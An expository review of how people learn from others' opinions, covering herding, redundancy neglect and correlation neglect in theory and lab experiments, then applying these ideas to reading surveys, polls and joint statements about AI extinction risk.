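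Fedyaeva and colleagues prove more generally that a wrong herd is certain to end if the value of education stays above some fixed level and educated people are likely enough to leave. The weak point is the assumption that people decide whether to pay as if they already knew what education is worth. Knowing that depends on reading others' choices correctly, which they can't yet do. After ten choices of B, a naive diner thinks the odds for B are about 1,000 to 1, so she expects to gain almost nothing from education. She would pay only if the subsidy covered nearly the whole cost.

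### When people pass on their interpretations

Conversation may also change people's models of others or of the evidence, though not necessarily for the better. In *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026), people share both their beliefs and their views of what each hypothesis predicts, and they may listen to different people about each. Their interpretations converge on a common one, close to those of the most influential people, and everyone then becomes certain of the hypothesis that best explains the data under that interpretation.

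The paper's running example is a vaccine, and the numbers here are invented. Ninety percent of people have had the vaccine, so if it did nothing, they would make up 90 percent of severe cases. They actually make up 60 percent, so the vaccine works well. Most people correctly expect that share from an effective vaccine, but one popular commentator thinks the share would be only 5 percent.

If people share only their beliefs and the commentator has a tenth of the influence, the accurate readings outweigh his and everyone concludes that the vaccine works. But if people also share interpretations, and he has 60 percent of the influence over those, people come to believe that if the vaccine worked, about 17 percent of severe cases would be among the vaccinated. The real data diverge from this prediction by 0.68, but from the prediction that the vaccine does nothing by only 0.45. So everyone becomes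 certain that the vaccine doesn't work, although hardly anyone would have believed the commentator's conclusion.

An accurate commentator with the same influence could also correct a population that misreads its data. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides show that if everyone starts with the right expectations for the data they see, sharing interpretations can't improve learning and may harm it. People in their model never check their interpretations against the data, which would be an important safeguard. Someone who saw 60 percent month after month might doubt that 17 percent was a sensible standard.

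### Caution as a partial remedy

A person with a wrong model may also do better by trusting it less. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) considers a learner who moves only part of the way from her current belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. The fraction she moves shrinks as she gathers observations, for example to 1/100 after the hundredth.

The learner described earlier never settles on a belief because she thinks that a fair coin's chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. If the cautious learner makes the same mistake and currently gives 0.75 a probability of 90 percent, Bayes' rule would move her to 96.4 percent after heads and 75 percent after tails. The average is 85.7 percent, so she tends to be pulled back towards the middle. Because her steps are small, the luck of individual tosses averages out and this pull determines where she ends up.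 She settles on giving each value a probability of one half, and so expects heads half of the time.

Bervoets and colleagues prove that such a learner's predictions converge on the best predictions that any mixture of her hypotheses can produce, whereas a Bayesian's converge on those of the best single hypothesis. A mixture can even make up for ignored correlations. For example, someone who wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are unrelated may still learn to predict how they occur together by mixing several hypotheses that each treat them as unrelated.

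However, good predictions do not necessarily identify the true state, and the theorem assumes that the data do not depend on what people believe. Caution wouldn't help the naive watchers in a wrong herd, because their false hypothesis already predicts the choices around them perfectly and no mixture can improve on it.

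## What experiments show people actually do

Anderson and Holt first produced herds in the laboratory in 1997. In the usual game, subjects take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter is drawing balls from. As in the restaurant queue, naive subjects and subjects who reason correctly mostly make the same choice, so experimenters can tell them apart only with a task that asks subjects how much evidence there is.

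### Adding numbers in single file

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, gave such a task to 168 students at University College London. Each student's private signal was the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 simulated coin flips. The student then estimated the sum of all signals so far, including their own. A perfect estimate earned £24, less 25p for each unit of error, down to zero. The signals add up just as log odds do, so students didn't need Bayes' rule.

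In half of the sessions, the students moved one at a time and saw all earlier entries. Each game had 24 moves, and each group played three games without learning the correct answers. If everybody reasons correctly, the best rule is to add one's own signal to the last entry. Suppose the first four entries are −8, −10, −6 and 6, and the fifth student has a signal of 2. She should enter 8, but a naive student would add all four entries to her signal and enter −16.

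From the fourth move on, 332 of 441 entries (75 percent) followed the correct rule exactly. By Eyster and colleagues' own classification, only 19 of the other entries were fully naive, 32 repeated the student's own signal, and most of the rest fitted no simple rule. Their abstract nevertheless attributes redundancy neglect to this remaining quarter. Of the 377 entries that missed the true sum, 72 percent missed it in the direction of naive inference.

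Students who followed the correct rule carried forward the mistakes of those who moved before them, so only 17 percent of entries after the third move matched the true sum. In one game, five students added up all the earlier entries, and the estimates passed 1,800 before later students brought them back towards zero. These mistakes usually did little harm. Students earned £18.25 on average, compared with £16.99 for those who used only their own signals, and the average would have been £18.51 if everyone had given 31 percent less weight to what they inferred from others.

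Players could do worse in longer sequences. Eyster and colleagues simulated games of 48 moves with roughly the observed mix of correct, naive and self-reliant players. The last player earned £8.26 on average, but would have earned £11.87 by adding up her own four signals and ignoring everyone else.

### Four people at a time

In the other sessions, four students moved at once in each of six periods. From period 3 on, the correct rule therefore required anti-imitation, with the weights worked out earlier. In period 3, 29 of 84 entries (35 percent) were exactly correct and 18 were fully naive. In the last three periods, 10 percent of entries were correct and 23 percent were fully naive. Eyster and colleagues know of no earlier evidence that people anti-imitate correctly.

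Some students seem to have discovered the rule through practice. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015), an earlier version of the paper, reports that correct entries in period 3 rose from 1 of 28 in the first game to 12 in the second and 16 in the third, although the students received no feedback between games. Practice did not help in the harder final periods, where at most 2 of 28 entries were correct in any game.

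The next table shows how much each signal from period 1 affected later entries. The students' figures are regression estimates, and the last two are imprecise, with standard errors of about 3 and 5.

| Period | Correct weight | Students' weight | Fully naive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 13.5 | 125 |
| 6 | 1 | 19.6 | 625 |

The students overweighted early signals heavily, but far less than naive inference predicts. One reason is that some of them noticed the numbers becoming absurd and entered moderate ones instead. By period 6, the average entry was more than 600 away from zero, while the true sum was usually between 10 and 70 away. A sum of 21 such signals has a standard deviation of about 46, so 600 is 13 standard deviations out. This bears on the objection that a learner with a wrong model should notice the mismatch.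 Some students did, but others kept adding, and their extreme entries outweighed the moderate ones.

Even perfect reasoning about the rule could fail badly. In one game, the true sum for a student in period 6 was −2. She applied the correct weights of 1, −3, 9, −27 and 81 to the totals of the five earlier periods, from the latest to the earliest:

$$-1174 - 3(-234) + 9(-230) - 27(-72) + 81(-18) + 10 = -2046 .$$

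This was the worst entry in the game. The rule works only if everyone before her has also followed it, and several had not.

Watching others cost these students money. They earned £14.93 on average, and would have earned £18.32 by entering their own signals. For the last three periods, the figures were £8.90 and £16.60. Any entry more than 96 away from the truth earned nothing, so the exact size of the most extreme entries means little. But a student who entered only her own signal would have been that far off less than 5 percent of the time.

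### One source behind several reports

A student in these games could not know how well the others reasoned. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann removed that difficulty by replacing the other people with computers. Their subjects, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate.

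One group saw all four estimates. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. The other group saw computer A's estimate, 12, and three messages, 10.5, 11 and 6, each of which averaged A's estimate with one of the others. These subjects had the same information, since they could double each message and subtract 12 to recover the original estimate. Someone who just averaged the four numbers would answer 9.88, because A's estimate would get 62.5 percent of the weight instead of 25 percent.

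The median answers in this task were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction of double counting. Enke and Zimmermann measure the error on a scale from 0, for a correct answer, to 1, for an answer that treats all the messages as independent. In their appendix, the median is 0.68 for subjects who saw the averaged messages and 0.05 for those who saw the original estimates. Most people were close to 0 or 1, so the average error reflects a mix of people who mostly avoid double counting and people who double-count almost fully, more than a mild error that everyone shares. Subjects with higher school grades and test scores made smaller errors.

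The subjects knew how the messages arose, because they could take part only after correctly working out what messages the computers would send in an example. This fits Eyster and Rabin's view that the problem is inattention rather than a false belief about other people. Tripling the payments made subjects spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the error, so laziness is a poor explanation.

Enke and Zimmermann then changed the task to find out what people had trouble with:

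- With only two computers and one averaged message, the error vanished. This version was very easy, because the averaged message was itself the correct answer.
- With two computers and more messages that repeated the same two estimates, the average error rose by 0.34, although the necessary arithmetic had not changed.
- When subjects met both kinds of information in turn, with instructions to watch which kind they had, the average error fell from 0.54 to 0.29.

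The last figure is close to the average of 0.24 among subjects who saw only independent estimates, who had nothing to double count. A hint to think carefully about what the computers were doing worked about as well. People can evidently do the calculation once they see the need for it. Enke and Zimmermann warn that such reminders probably work only in the situation they address, so someone who learns that two newspapers share a press agency may still miss the shared source behind two forecasts.

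Subjects also showed signs of double counting in more natural settings, such as when they made estimates after reading real newspaper reports of economic forecasts. In these reports, a German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own. In an experimental market, traders saw each other's bids and learned the true value after every round, but they learned little from their losses. Prices were still too high when double counting made people too optimistic, and too low when it made them too pessimistic.

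Double counting a single source has milder effects here than in the queue. The estimates are still right on average, but they respond too strongly to whatever the shared source reports. In the container task above, the true number was 10, so the naive answer happened to be closer than the correct one. People would learn very little from feedback on a few such cases.

### Denser networks

Dasaratha and He predicted that naive people learn less in denser networks, and tested this with 1,040 subjects on Amazon's online labour platform. Subjects took turns in sequences of 40, and each guessed which of two states was true after seeing some earlier subjects' guesses and a private signal that was right 69 percent of the time. The chance of seeing each earlier guess was 25 percent in sparse networks and 75 percent in dense ones. Before collecting the data, Dasaratha and He registered their main comparison,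 the accuracy of the last eight subjects in each sequence.

The next table compares the results with their predictions for naive and correct subjects.

| Last eight subjects in the sequence | Sparse network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Fully naive subjects | about 88% | about 78% |
| Subjects who reason correctly | no exact figure | at least 96.8% |

Watching others raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks and 4.1 points in dense ones. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time if density had no effect. Subjects who drew correct inferences would be almost perfect in dense networks, so they could not do much better in sparse ones. Naive inference also predicts that density helps early movers and hurts late ones. Subjects in positions 10 to 20 did slightly better in dense networks, and accuracy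 across all forty positions did not differ significantly between sparse and dense networks.

Subjects were about equally willing to follow others in sparse and dense networks. The last eight subjects went against their own signals 138 times out of 1,040 in sparse networks and 136 times in dense ones. When they did, they were right 82 percent of the time in sparse networks but only 71 percent in dense ones.

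In a second experiment with 624 subjects, the first 32 people in each sequence saw nobody else's guesses, so their own guesses were independent evidence. The last subjects were right 72.5 percent of the time in dense networks, where they saw many guesses, and 68.2 percent in sparse ones, where they saw few. So confusion at seeing many guesses did not cause the harm in the first experiment. The evidence that misleading early signals do more damage in dense networks is weaker, with a p-value of 0.09.

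### How far people think about others' thinking

To discount a repeated source, people have to think about what others inferred from watching those before them. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, measured how far subjects carry this reasoning. They used the standard urn game but charged a small fee for each private signal. If everyone reasoned perfectly, only the first player would buy a signal and the others would follow her. Subjects bought far more signals than this.

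Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated a separate amount of noise for each level of a subject's reasoning: the noise in her own choices, the noise she attributes to others' choices, the noise she thinks others attribute to the choices of still others, and so on. Subjects' reasoning became noisier at each level and stopped after a few levels. Naive inference is the special case in which the first two levels have no noise and the third is pure noise.

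Eyster and colleagues fitted a similar model to their own data. When people moved one at a time, each added level of reasoning improved the fit up to the fifth, the highest they tried. When four people moved at once, levels beyond the third improved it little. Similar students therefore reasoned further when the structure was simpler, so it is hard to describe redundancy neglect as a fixed trait.

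People may also simply follow the majority around them. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) studied 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico. Each person received one private signal about which of two states was true, then guessed repeatedly, seeing her neighbours' latest guesses each time. The researchers compared Bayesian reasoning with a version of DeGroot's rule, in which a person adopts the majority guess among her neighbours and herself. They estimated that 10 percent of the villagers and 50 percent of the students were Bayesian. In an earlier version of the paper, according to Eyster and colleagues, a model in which everybody followed DeGroot's rule fitted the data better than any mixture of the two types. The gap between villagers and students suggests that results from students, who supply much of the other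 evidence, may not generalise.

### Do people follow others too little?

The largest body of evidence seems to point the other way. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments with the standard urn game. He used the data to estimate which choice paid best in each situation, given how the other subjects actually behaved rather than how perfect reasoners would. Subjects gave their own information far too much weight. When it paid to follow others against their own signal, they earned only 53 percent of what they could have, little more than by choosing at random.

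Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) disputed how large this failure is. According to *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), they used more data and a modified method and still found that subjects overweight their own signals, but by less than Weizsäcker had estimated. Agranov and colleagues also cite De Filippis and others (2022), who found the overweighting only where a subject's signal conflicted with what others had done.

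The second experiment by Dasaratha and He also suggests that people leave much of the available information unused. The first 32 subjects saw no one else's guesses and used their own signals correctly 82 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the strength of their signals, each guess was right about 62 percent of the time. A later subject in the dense condition saw about 24 of these guesses, so she would have been right nearly nine times in ten by following the majority and ignoring her own signal. Later subjects in that condition were actually right 72.5 percent of the time.

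Papers disagree about what Weizsäcker's 2010 study shows. Eyster and colleagues, who include Weizsäcker, cite it as evidence that people are too ready to follow a consensus, whereas Dasaratha and He, and also Agranov and colleagues, cite it as evidence that people follow others too little. The study fits the second description better. Eyster and colleagues note that its subjects did better when all their predecessors agreed. But they also say that imitation is almost always the best choice in these games, so this result doesn't show that people follow too much.

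Some evidence suggests that people follow large crowds too much. According to Eyster and colleagues, March and Ziegelmeyer (2015) found that subjects with very precise private information tend to lose out when a sufficiently large crowd of less informed players contradicts them. People may therefore typically underuse others' information in short sequences, when the crowd is small, and herd naively only once it has grown.

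### Too little weight on others, too much on the earliest

Eyster and Rabin's answer is the distinction they drew for cursed players, between the weight on others as a whole and its division between early and late movers. An invented rule for the four-at-a-time game shows that a person can err in opposite directions on the two. Suppose every student adds only a fifth of each earlier entry to her own signal. In period 2, she gives the signals of others a weight of 0.2 when it should be 1. By period 6, the weights on the signals from periods 1 to 5 are

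$$2.10,\quad 1.17,\quad 0.65,\quad 0.36,\quad 0.20 .$$

She gives signals from the first of the five periods more than twice their proper weight, and signals from the last three too little. Each period's signals count 1.8 times as much as the next period's, however little she trusts any one person.

Dasaratha and He's subjects put too little weight on others' choices and also double-counted them. They went against their own signals only 37 percent as often as fully naive subjects would, yet they still learned less when the network was denser. The two errors can therefore occur together, so Weizsäcker's result does not refute redundancy neglect. The result does not support redundancy neglect either, because naive and correct players usually make the same choices in the standard urn game.

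*Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021) tests Eyster and Rabin's idea of redundancy neglect, in which people overlook the repeated information in earlier opinions, against overconfidence, in which people trust their own information more than other people's. Subjects took turns stating their beliefs about the value of a good, each after seeing a private signal and the earlier statements. Because subjects could state any belief, the data could show how much weight they gave each predecessor. The results fitted overconfidence and did not fit redundancy neglect.

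This agrees with the single-file results from London, where only about 4 percent of entries after the third move were fully naive. Subjects double-counted heavily when the people they observed had drawn on the same source without hearing each other, as in the four-at-a-time game and the container task. They double-counted little when each person had heard everyone before her and the last statement already contained everything. Eyster and Rabin are therefore right that the two questions differ, but people follow their theory least in the naive queue, where it is simplest.

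### When repetition is worth something

In the container task, a repeated message has no value because the computers never make mistakes. When messages come from people, who do make mistakes, repetition can help even if nobody has new evidence. Agranov and colleagues showed this with groups of eight at two American universities. An urn held six balls of one colour and four of another. In each of twenty rounds, every subject drew one ball, replaced it and guessed the majority colour. The full experiment had 606 subjects and several versions.

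In one version, subjects saw everybody's draws. In another, they saw the same draws and everybody's past guesses. The guesses added no evidence about the urn, so a perfect reasoner would ignore them, and someone who double counted might do worse after seeing them. But the subjects who saw the guesses were right about 5 percent more often and agreed with each other about 10 percent more. The benefit was concentrated in cases where the count was close, when subjects chose the colour that had come up more often 79 percent of the time if they saw the guesses and 73 percent if they did not. When the count was lopsided, they followed the draws whatever others did.

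The likely explanation is that each guess shows how someone else read the common data. Suppose seven people each read a close count correctly three times in four, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 93 percent of the time. In a real group, people copy each other, so their mistakes are correlated and the gain is smaller.

Participants in both versions gave the correct answer far less often than perfect reasoners, who would give it more than 99 percent of the time by the last round. The comparison between versions also calls for some caution, because all the sessions without guesses took place online, while half of those with guesses took place in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found no significant difference between the online and laboratory sessions of the version with guesses. They also cite an experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020) in which seeing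 a partner's guesses made no significant difference to pairs, so seeing guesses may help only in larger groups.

Agreement among people who read the same evidence can be a good reason to think they read it correctly, but it doesn't make the evidence itself any better.

### One report repeated, or several reports

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil tested how people respond to written claims backed by a true consensus, in which several sources rest on independent primary sources, or a false one, in which they all rest on a single primary source. Across four experiments, people were equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, even right after they had said that a true consensus was more believable.

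So people can know the principle and fail to apply it, as Enke and Zimmermann's subjects did. But whether equal confidence is a mistake depends on what a reader can assume about the sources. Suppose a study is right 80 percent of the time and a news outlet reports its finding correctly 90 percent of the time. The table shows how confident a reader who starts from even odds should be in the finding.

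| What the reader has seen | Proper confidence |
|---|---|
| One report of one study | 74% |
| Two reports of the same study | 79% |
| Four reports of the same study | 80% |
| Four reports, each of a different and independent study | 98.5% |

Extra reports of the same study show that the outlets have described it correctly. This can justify slightly more confidence, but never more than the 80 percent that the study itself deserves.

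The gap shrinks when the reader is unsure that the studies are independent. Suppose she has read four studies directly, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, and thinks there is an even chance that they share a method or data set that would make them all right or all wrong together. The probability that all four are right is then about 0.605, and the probability that all four are wrong is about 0.101. If the four agree, she should be 86 percent confident in their conclusion, compared with 99.6 percent if she were certain they were independent. Her confidence should therefore be only slightly higher after four studies than after one, but an experimenter who assumes independence would wrongly attribute her caution to an illusion.

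Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested this explanation in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*. When they left it unclear whether the primary sources were independent, people again failed to distinguish true from false consensus. When they made the independence clear and measured confidence against a case without consensus, people gave more weight to true consensus. So part of the original effect probably reflects reasonable doubt about whether the sources were independent. Such doubt doesn't explain the double counting in the container task, where subjects knew exactly which messages shared a source.

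In experiments from both lines of research, people discounted repetition much better when someone made clear how the sources were connected than when they had to discover the shared source themselves.

### From the laboratory to real opinion

In all the economists' games described here, the experimenter knows the correct answer and can work out how much each subject should have learned from others. With real opinions, usually nobody knows who heard what from whom, so there is no agreed benchmark for judging whether a belief is overconfident. Someone who gives ten agreeing colleagues the weight of five independent ones may be double counting, or she may know that half of them reached their views on their own.

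Subjects also usually know far more about how information reaches them than people outside the lab do. Eyster and colleagues' students knew that four people moved at a time, and Enke and Zimmermann's saw a diagram of the computers. Eyster and colleagues think their task may therefore understate redundancy neglect, because it makes the logic clearer than any real situation would. They also think it may overstate the neglect, because people might be better at discounting copied opinions in ordinary life than at adding and subtracting columns of numbers, but they can't tell from their data which is true.

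The laboratory sequences are short. The longest described here had 40 people, and most subjects made only a few decisions. The theorems about lasting false certainty concern infinite sequences, so the experiments can show only whether people weight early signals too heavily along the way. A ninety-minute game without feedback cannot show whether people would reconsider after years of disappointing results. The market experiment did give feedback, but only over a limited number of rounds.

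The subjects had no personal stake in whether an urn was red or green, and they risked no friendships by giving an unpopular answer. Outside the laboratory, people choose whom to listen to, often people who already agree with them, and they have reasons to state opinions that they only half hold. Experimenters assign the neighbours and pay for accuracy to remove these influences and isolate the error in reasoning. The measured error is therefore best read as evidence about how people combine reports once they have them, and it can't be used to estimate how far a particular real consensus has gone wrong.

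## Reading surveys and joint statements about AI risk

Nobody can yet check how much harm advanced AI will do, so people who want to judge the danger often read what AI researchers say about it. Much like the diner in the queue, they see opinions, and what they should conclude depends on how those opinions came about.

### How AI Impacts asks researchers

The longest-running series of such opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016, it has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will match humans and how well or badly that will turn out. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026.

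| Year of the answers | Respondents | Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | Median chance of extinction or something as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The figures in the last column are not strictly comparable. The 2016 and 2022 figures are for a question about "extremely bad" long-run effects such as extinction. The two later figures are for a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

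Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, so they could not have been reacting to events in 2026. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

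The response rate was 10 percent, and 51 percent of those who answered put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10 percent or more. In principle, the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if none of the people who did not reply would have put the chance that high, to about 95 percent, if all of them would have.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 round, gives reasons to think the real distortion is much smaller. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents were paid, so people without strong views had a reason to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only about one in ten said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median 5 percent chance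 of extinction or a similar outcome, the same as everyone else.

The last comparison is the most persuasive, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey in order to campaign about it. But it comes from the 2023 round. By the next round, the response rate had fallen from 15 to 10 percent and the median had risen from 5 to 10 percent. A change in who replied could explain part of that rise.

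The wording of a question has a large effect on the dates people forecast. Respondents in 2024 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The second date should not be much later than the first, since a machine that does every task better could presumably do every job. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends quoting a range instead of a single year. It gives full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103.

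The extinction estimates are steadier. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of three versions of that question, and in 2024 the average was 18.3 percent for the general version and 18.2 percent for all three together. However, the three versions are closely related. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2 percent from a similar question in a different survey, compared with 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey.

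Respondents filled in the questionnaire separately, but they had some exposure to other people's views. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 questionnaire contained an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI. AI Impacts has kept nearly all of the questions since. The 2023 invitation also linked to results from earlier rounds. AI Impacts points out that the linked pages did not give extinction much prominence, but respondents could have read about the extinction results elsewhere. Some had probably answered an earlier round.

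### Panels, statements and quick polls

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The eight waves are not independent surveys because they draw on the same panel, and the results depend heavily on whom the institute chose to invite. But a panel's members build up a record. The institute asks them for specific forecasts and later measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of an article by that news agency.

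A joint statement has no response rate, so readers can't tell whether someone who didn't sign refused, disliked the wording or never received the text. Organisers also show everyone the same version, so readers can't see how the wording affected who signed. The one-sentence statement of 2023 called for the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

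The same people's views often appear in several documents. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, signed both statements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has more than twenty authors, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio also appears in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and he was one of the specialists WIRED interviewed, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. A reader who saw all five could easily count his view as five separate warnings.

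Hearing from the same person again can still be informative. Bengio has said that he once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries and now thinks it may take only a few years. If new evidence changed his mind, his later statements contain information that the earlier ones did not, though they are still one person's reading of that evidence.

One event also prompted many of the warnings in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says his thread prompted a string of others at AI companies to speak out. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) covered some of the reactions two days later.

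Palisade Research, a non-profit, then interviewed current and former employees of the same companies on video. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. The sample is not representative, according to Palisade, because Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented.

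Other surveys took place while these warnings were in the news, including a poll of 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46 percent see a significant or moderate risk. The poll probably measured, in part, people's reactions to that week's headlines. Citing the result as further evidence of danger would count the original warnings twice. The same caution applies, less strongly, to a poll of 103 AI researchers that the outlet Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October.

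Sceptical claims need the same scrutiny. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. This is probably the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4 percent response rate and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a 4 percent response rate leaves even more room for error than a 10 percent one. The two results are also compatible, because someone can think that extinction has a 10 percent chance and still name misinformation as her main concern. In AI Impacts' latest round, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with about 45 percent for scenarios involving powerful AI with badly set goals or AI that causes a catastrophe.

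Individual sceptics can share sources too. In WIRED's interviews, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. Ten articles repeating this objection would still contain only one objection, though a serious one, because there is no record of past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a frequency.

### What a thousand opinions are worth

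A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose $n$ people each estimate the same quantity. Every estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be as accurate as the $n$ dependent ones:

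$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Number of estimates | Worth if $r = 0.01$ | Worth if $r = 0.1$ | Worth if $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand estimates are worth about ten independent ones, and adding more like them can never take the total above ten. The 1,489 people who answered AI Impacts' extinction questions would then be worth 9.94 independent estimates, and doubling their number would raise this to 9.97. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would instead raise it from 9.94 to 10.94, a gain more than thirty times as large.

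The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true value can't be estimated from the survey answers alone. If everyone has read the same mistaken argument, it shifts all their answers in the same direction, but the spread between the answers reflects only the errors they don't share. Estimating $r$ requires questions whose answers have become known, so that someone can check whether people erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could eventually provide such questions for short-term forecasts, though errors about extinction might be more or less closely related than errors about next year's benchmarks.

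The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate and equally connected to everyone else. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) take the formula from Clemen and Winkler and note in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that it applies to normally distributed errors. Their exact figures for yes-or-no reports are a little lower. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports when the correlation is 0.3 and 1.27 when it is 0.6, compared with 1.88 and 1.36 under the formula.

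Shared wording is one easily seen source of correlated error. Everyone who answered the question about occupations read the same wording, so inviting more people would not have brought their answers closer to those of people asked about tasks.

A large survey is still useful for learning what AI researchers believe, and 1,489 answers are far better than ten for this, provided that the people who replied resemble those who did not. The formula concerns whether those beliefs are true, which is easy to confuse with the question of what researchers believe.

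### Counting the same opinion again

Readers can go wrong in at least five ways, listed here roughly in order of how likely they seem. The ranking is a conjecture based on experiments with urns, containers and columns of numbers, not on measurements of people who read the news.

Double counting, the error with the strongest experimental support, is easy to make here because news reports and statements rarely make their common sources obvious. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers is an example. According to the headline of Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40 percent want to slow the development of advanced systems. According to a heading in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than one in two want to ease off, a figure that includes the 15.7 percent who prefer a temporary halt. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving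 systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping, apparently on the basis of the same poll. Someone who reads all three could take them for three polls. Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, the 40 percent figure would be uncertain by almost ten points in either direction.

The error from double-counting depends on how a reader combines the reports. Suppose she starts out thinking extinction has a 1 percent chance, and an expert whom she assumes started from the same point says 10 percent. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1:9, so she infers that the expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, and she adopts 10 percent herself. If she then reads the same estimate again and mistakes it for another expert's independent view, she multiplies the odds by 11 again and reaches 55 percent. Making the same mistake with a third report takes her to 93 percent.

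The same mistake would reassure a reader who started at 50 percent. She would treat each report of 10 percent as evidence of 9 to 1 against extinction, so two reports would bring her down to about 1 percent. Double counting pushes a reader further in the direction the first report moved her. Many people probably average the numbers they read instead of multiplying odds. Repetition then leaves their estimate at 10 percent but makes them too sure of it.

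Subjects in the container task double-counted even though they knew exactly how the messages arose, and readers of news about AI usually know less about how the articles they read arose. A reminder to think about the sources helped the subjects, so it may help readers to list the polls and people behind the articles instead of counting the articles.

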